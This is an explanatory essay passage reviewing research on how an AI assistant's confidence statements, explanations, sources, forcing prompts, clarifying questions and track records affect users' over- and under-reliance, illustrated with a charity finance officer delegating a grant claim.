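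Suppose the officer's agent asks for permission 40 times while it prepares a claim, and she spends 12 seconds on each request. That takes 8 minutes, the same time the cost model assigns to checking the finished form. She would do better to tell the agent at the start how to date the grants, let it read the ledger and fill in the form without asking, and have it stop before it files the claim. She can then spend the 8 minutes comparing the form with the ledger. Like the doctors who sent faulty replies unchanged, she will gain little from reviewing the form if she only glances at it.

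## How an assistant's behaviour can correct over-trust and under-trust

If the officer only glances at the finished form, the assistant could still help by marking the lines she should doubt or by making her think before she sees its answer. But some such measures just make people more suspicious of everything, as the literacy text did in the Estonian trial. How people treat the AI's right answers therefore matters as well as how they treat its wrong ones.

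### Stated confidence

An assistant that says how sure it is could reduce both over-trust and under-trust, if people rely more on the answers it is sure of and less on the rest. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the assistant is right. For example, a calibrated assistant is right about nine in ten of the claims it marks "90% sure".

Besides being calibrated, an assistant's confidence labels need to separate the claims that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Suppose the assistant gets 80 claims in 100 right and marks them all "80% sure". The labels are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the officer find the 20 wrong claims. A second assistant also gets 80 right, but marks 50 claims "98% sure", of which 49 are right, and the other 50 "62% sure", of which 31 are right. With the second assistant, she can send the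 first 50 without checking them and check the rest. In the cost model, each check she skips saves her nearly 4 minutes on average. But if the claims marked 98% were right only 90% of the time, each skipped check would lose her nearly 14 minutes on average, so an overconfident label can lose her more time than an accurate one saves.

Language models have some information about how likely their answers are to be right that their wording doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people and three models, all now old. They measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random,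 the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" made people less confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be right. However, the researchers selected responses whose wording already matched, so they didn't test an assistant that adjusts its wording as it goes.

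Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people who have no better one, but the officer can check the ledger to find one.

Showing people an AI's confidence can also mislead them if that confidence is poorly calibrated. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice when the confidence was suitably low, but more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident. The trivia agents' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated.

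More detailed information about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others shading on uncertain words. The shading made people agree with the AI more. The step-by-step scores led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. No version reliably improved accuracy. But the versions also differed in how they calculated and displayed uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the results.

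An assistant may help people more by showing a confidence figure that differs from the accurate one. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that people made better decisions when a calibrated model's confidence was adjusted to allow for the way people misjudge probabilities. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices became better at judging their own chances of being right only when the AI understated its confidence, apparently because they had been too sure of themselves. Understating confidence may teach people caution, but it may also lead them to under-rely on the AI, since an officer who took the figure literally would check claims that didn't need it.

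### Explanations and cited evidence

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of designers' hope that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered law school admission questions, with about 100 people in each version of each task. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations tended to make people rely on the AI more whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

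Sources seem to work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was sometimes wrong.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
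|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Three links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Links without an explanation reduced both errors, though people still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers. They opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and links made them more confident even in wrong answers. The researchers found all the links in this experiment to be real and relevant, which users can't count on in general.

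People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one answer, the assistant said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures showing that about half do. Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight such contradictions.

Explanations that cite evidence may also help. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited clues from the question. But teams were also drawn to superficial features, such as quotation marks and wording that resembled the question. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right, but it had less influence on which answer teams chose. The agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways, so these results don't prove that the citations caused the improvement.

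Persuasive advice can also raise confidence without improving judgment. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged whether claims were true, then judged them again after receiving advice in one of several styles. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that did not significantly improve accuracy.

Everyday answers rarely give users much to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges from shared chatbot conversations, the latest from October 2025. Among the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Saved conversations may not preserve every link, so the true share with links is probably higher. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The records don't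 show how often users checked elsewhere.

A claim form that cites ledger lines would probably help the officer more than an explanation of why the total is plausible, because she could accept the explanation without opening the ledger.

### A pause or a first answer

Another approach is to use what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, give their own answer first or click a button to see it.

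| | Advice shown immediately | Wait, answer first or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, so the designs probably also caused some under-reliance. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't.

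Newer trials with language models are no more encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before deciding, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

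In the paper, people who got questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. The safest conclusion is that some questions are worse than others, although according to the paper's summary, questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing over-reliance. People found the what-if questions more helpful, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between the two types.

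*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another trial, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but the measures generally did not help people tell when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

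Making people ask for the AI's answer also seems to do little when they are eager to see it. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI was almost always wrong. Unpaid participants got 11% of the questions right when they had to request its answer, and 7% in a separate experiment where the answer appeared automatically.

Forcing designs are also harder to apply to longer work. Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but completing the claim herself before seeing the assistant's version would take the officer the half hour she hoped to save. The assistant could instead ask her for one important fact, such as the year each grant belongs in, and then show her any line that doesn't match her answer. This would take perhaps a minute and give her something to compare the form with.

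### Information before delegating

Someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know how well the assistant does that kind of task and whether anything makes this case harder than usual. Confidence scores and sources arrive with the answer, which is too late to help with that decision.

Telling people an assistant's overall accuracy may not be enough to correct under-trust. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, although they had become more confident. If the AI performed as described, they would have done far better by always following it. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, despite having been told how accurate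 it was.

Telling people about an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses looks more promising. *Beyond Predictions* tested an AI that assessed its own abilities as it gave advice. People followed its correct advice more often than correct advice given without such an assessment. They were also slightly less likely to be misled by it than by an AI that showed only its confidence, but that difference may be due to chance. The Australian health animation had a similarly selective effect.

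Users can also learn from a record of results. The order in which the trivia teams picked their agents came to resemble the agents' performance. Its correlation with points scored was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, though with only eight agents in each, the online figure could be due to chance. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users an AI's successes and failures in each subject as the evidence builds up.

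The charity's assistant could show the officer that she had accepted 99 of its last 100 totals but corrected 8 of its last 20 grant dates. She would know to delegate the totals and work out the grant dates herself. The assistant could also warn her that two grants in this month's ledger have no award letter. But her corrections include only the errors she noticed, so a record based on them would overstate the assistant's accuracy. The record should start again when the model changes.

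### Asking questions and handing work back

An assistant that asks what the user wants instead of guessing should give a better answer, but its questions may also make the user less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of the people two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person got one sound answer and two that broke a requirement in the instructions.

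People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown this change in behaviour. They also got answers tailored to their preferences, which may have contributed to the effect.

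They were particularly likely to miss errors close to what the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves or hire an installer, then follow that choice but miss the installation deadline. Similarly, if the charity's assistant asks the officer how to group the heating costs and then groups them her way, she may be less likely to notice that the total is wrong.

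This is a reason to follow up on the questions rather than stop asking them. The faulty answers were part of the experiment, but in ordinary use a good question can prevent an error. After asking about the heating costs, the assistant could list her original requirements beside the parts of the report that meet them. The trial didn't test this, but the list would direct her attention to the kind of error that people missed in the trial.

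An assistant can also **say what it did not check**. If it says "I added up the ledger but did not compare the grants with their award letters", the officer knows where to look. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not provide this information. The closest evidence is about general expressions of doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A specific statement should cause less needless suspicion because it doesn't cast doubt on the rest of the work, but it could also lead people to assume that everything else was checked properly.

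Finally, an assistant can do part of a task and **return the rest**. Suppose it gets only one in five claims right when they involve a grant that covers two years. In the cost model, the officer spends an average of 76 minutes on such a claim if she checks the assistant's version. If the assistant returns the claim after she has written the prompt, she needs 62 minutes to do it herself, which saves her 14 minutes. But if it returns a claim of the kind it gets right 80% of the time, she loses 35.5 minutes. An assistant that returns work too readily forces its user to under-rely on it. It should therefore return work only when it can tell hard cases from easy ones. The models studied by Steyvers and colleagues did this better than their users, but still imperfectly.

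### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish guidelines for this kind of conduct. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reliance is acceptable if users would endorse it on reflection, and that Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should express uncertainty when doing so should affect the user's behaviour.

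By Anthropic's standard, the finance officer can reasonably let the assistant fill in a form she doesn't want to do herself, while a trainee who wants to learn bookkeeping might later regret doing the same. The assistant can't tell from a request to "do the claim" which of them it is helping, so it has to ask or look for other clues.

Models don't necessarily follow published guidelines, and there is little direct evidence on these points. Biswas and Lin's analysis of conversations suggests that answers often appealed to evidence without making it easy to inspect, but most of those conversations predate the current models. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models did much less than people to make sure they had understood a request, and tended to proceed as if they had. Assistants now ask more clarifying questions, but the new trial shows that a model could follow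 a guideline about asking them and still leave its users less careful. A good test would therefore measure what users do as well as what the model says.

### More friction or fewer prompts

Researchers and developers disagree about whether assistants should make users think harder or ask less of them. The best evidence for making users think harder comes from the meal experiment, where people followed wrong advice less often when they had to wait for it, answer before seeing it or click to see it. Supporters can also cite the trial of clarifying questions, in which a smoother and more satisfying exchange led people to review less. If people stop checking because the exchange feels easy, making it a little harder is a reasonable response.

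The best evidence for automated checks is Anthropic's test of permission prompts. An automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and people caught fewer late in a session than early on. Permission prompts also take time. If an agent asks for permission 40 times during a claim and each request adds a 30-second wait, that adds 20 minutes to a job the officer could do alone in 30 minutes.

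But the two sides are partly talking about different errors. An automated check needs no information about the charity to detect a command that deletes files, but it will probably miss a grant in the wrong year if the award letter is in the officer's desk. Making her wait 30 seconds won't help her judge a command she doesn't understand. Friction is worthwhile mainly where the user has information that the assistant lacks, and where it is rare enough that she still pays attention.

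Automated checks could also encourage over-trust. People in the medical experiment looked things up less when they saw uncertainty scores for each step, and a "checked" label might have the same effect on the officer. If the software has compared the totals with the ledger but not the grants with their letters, the label should make that clear.
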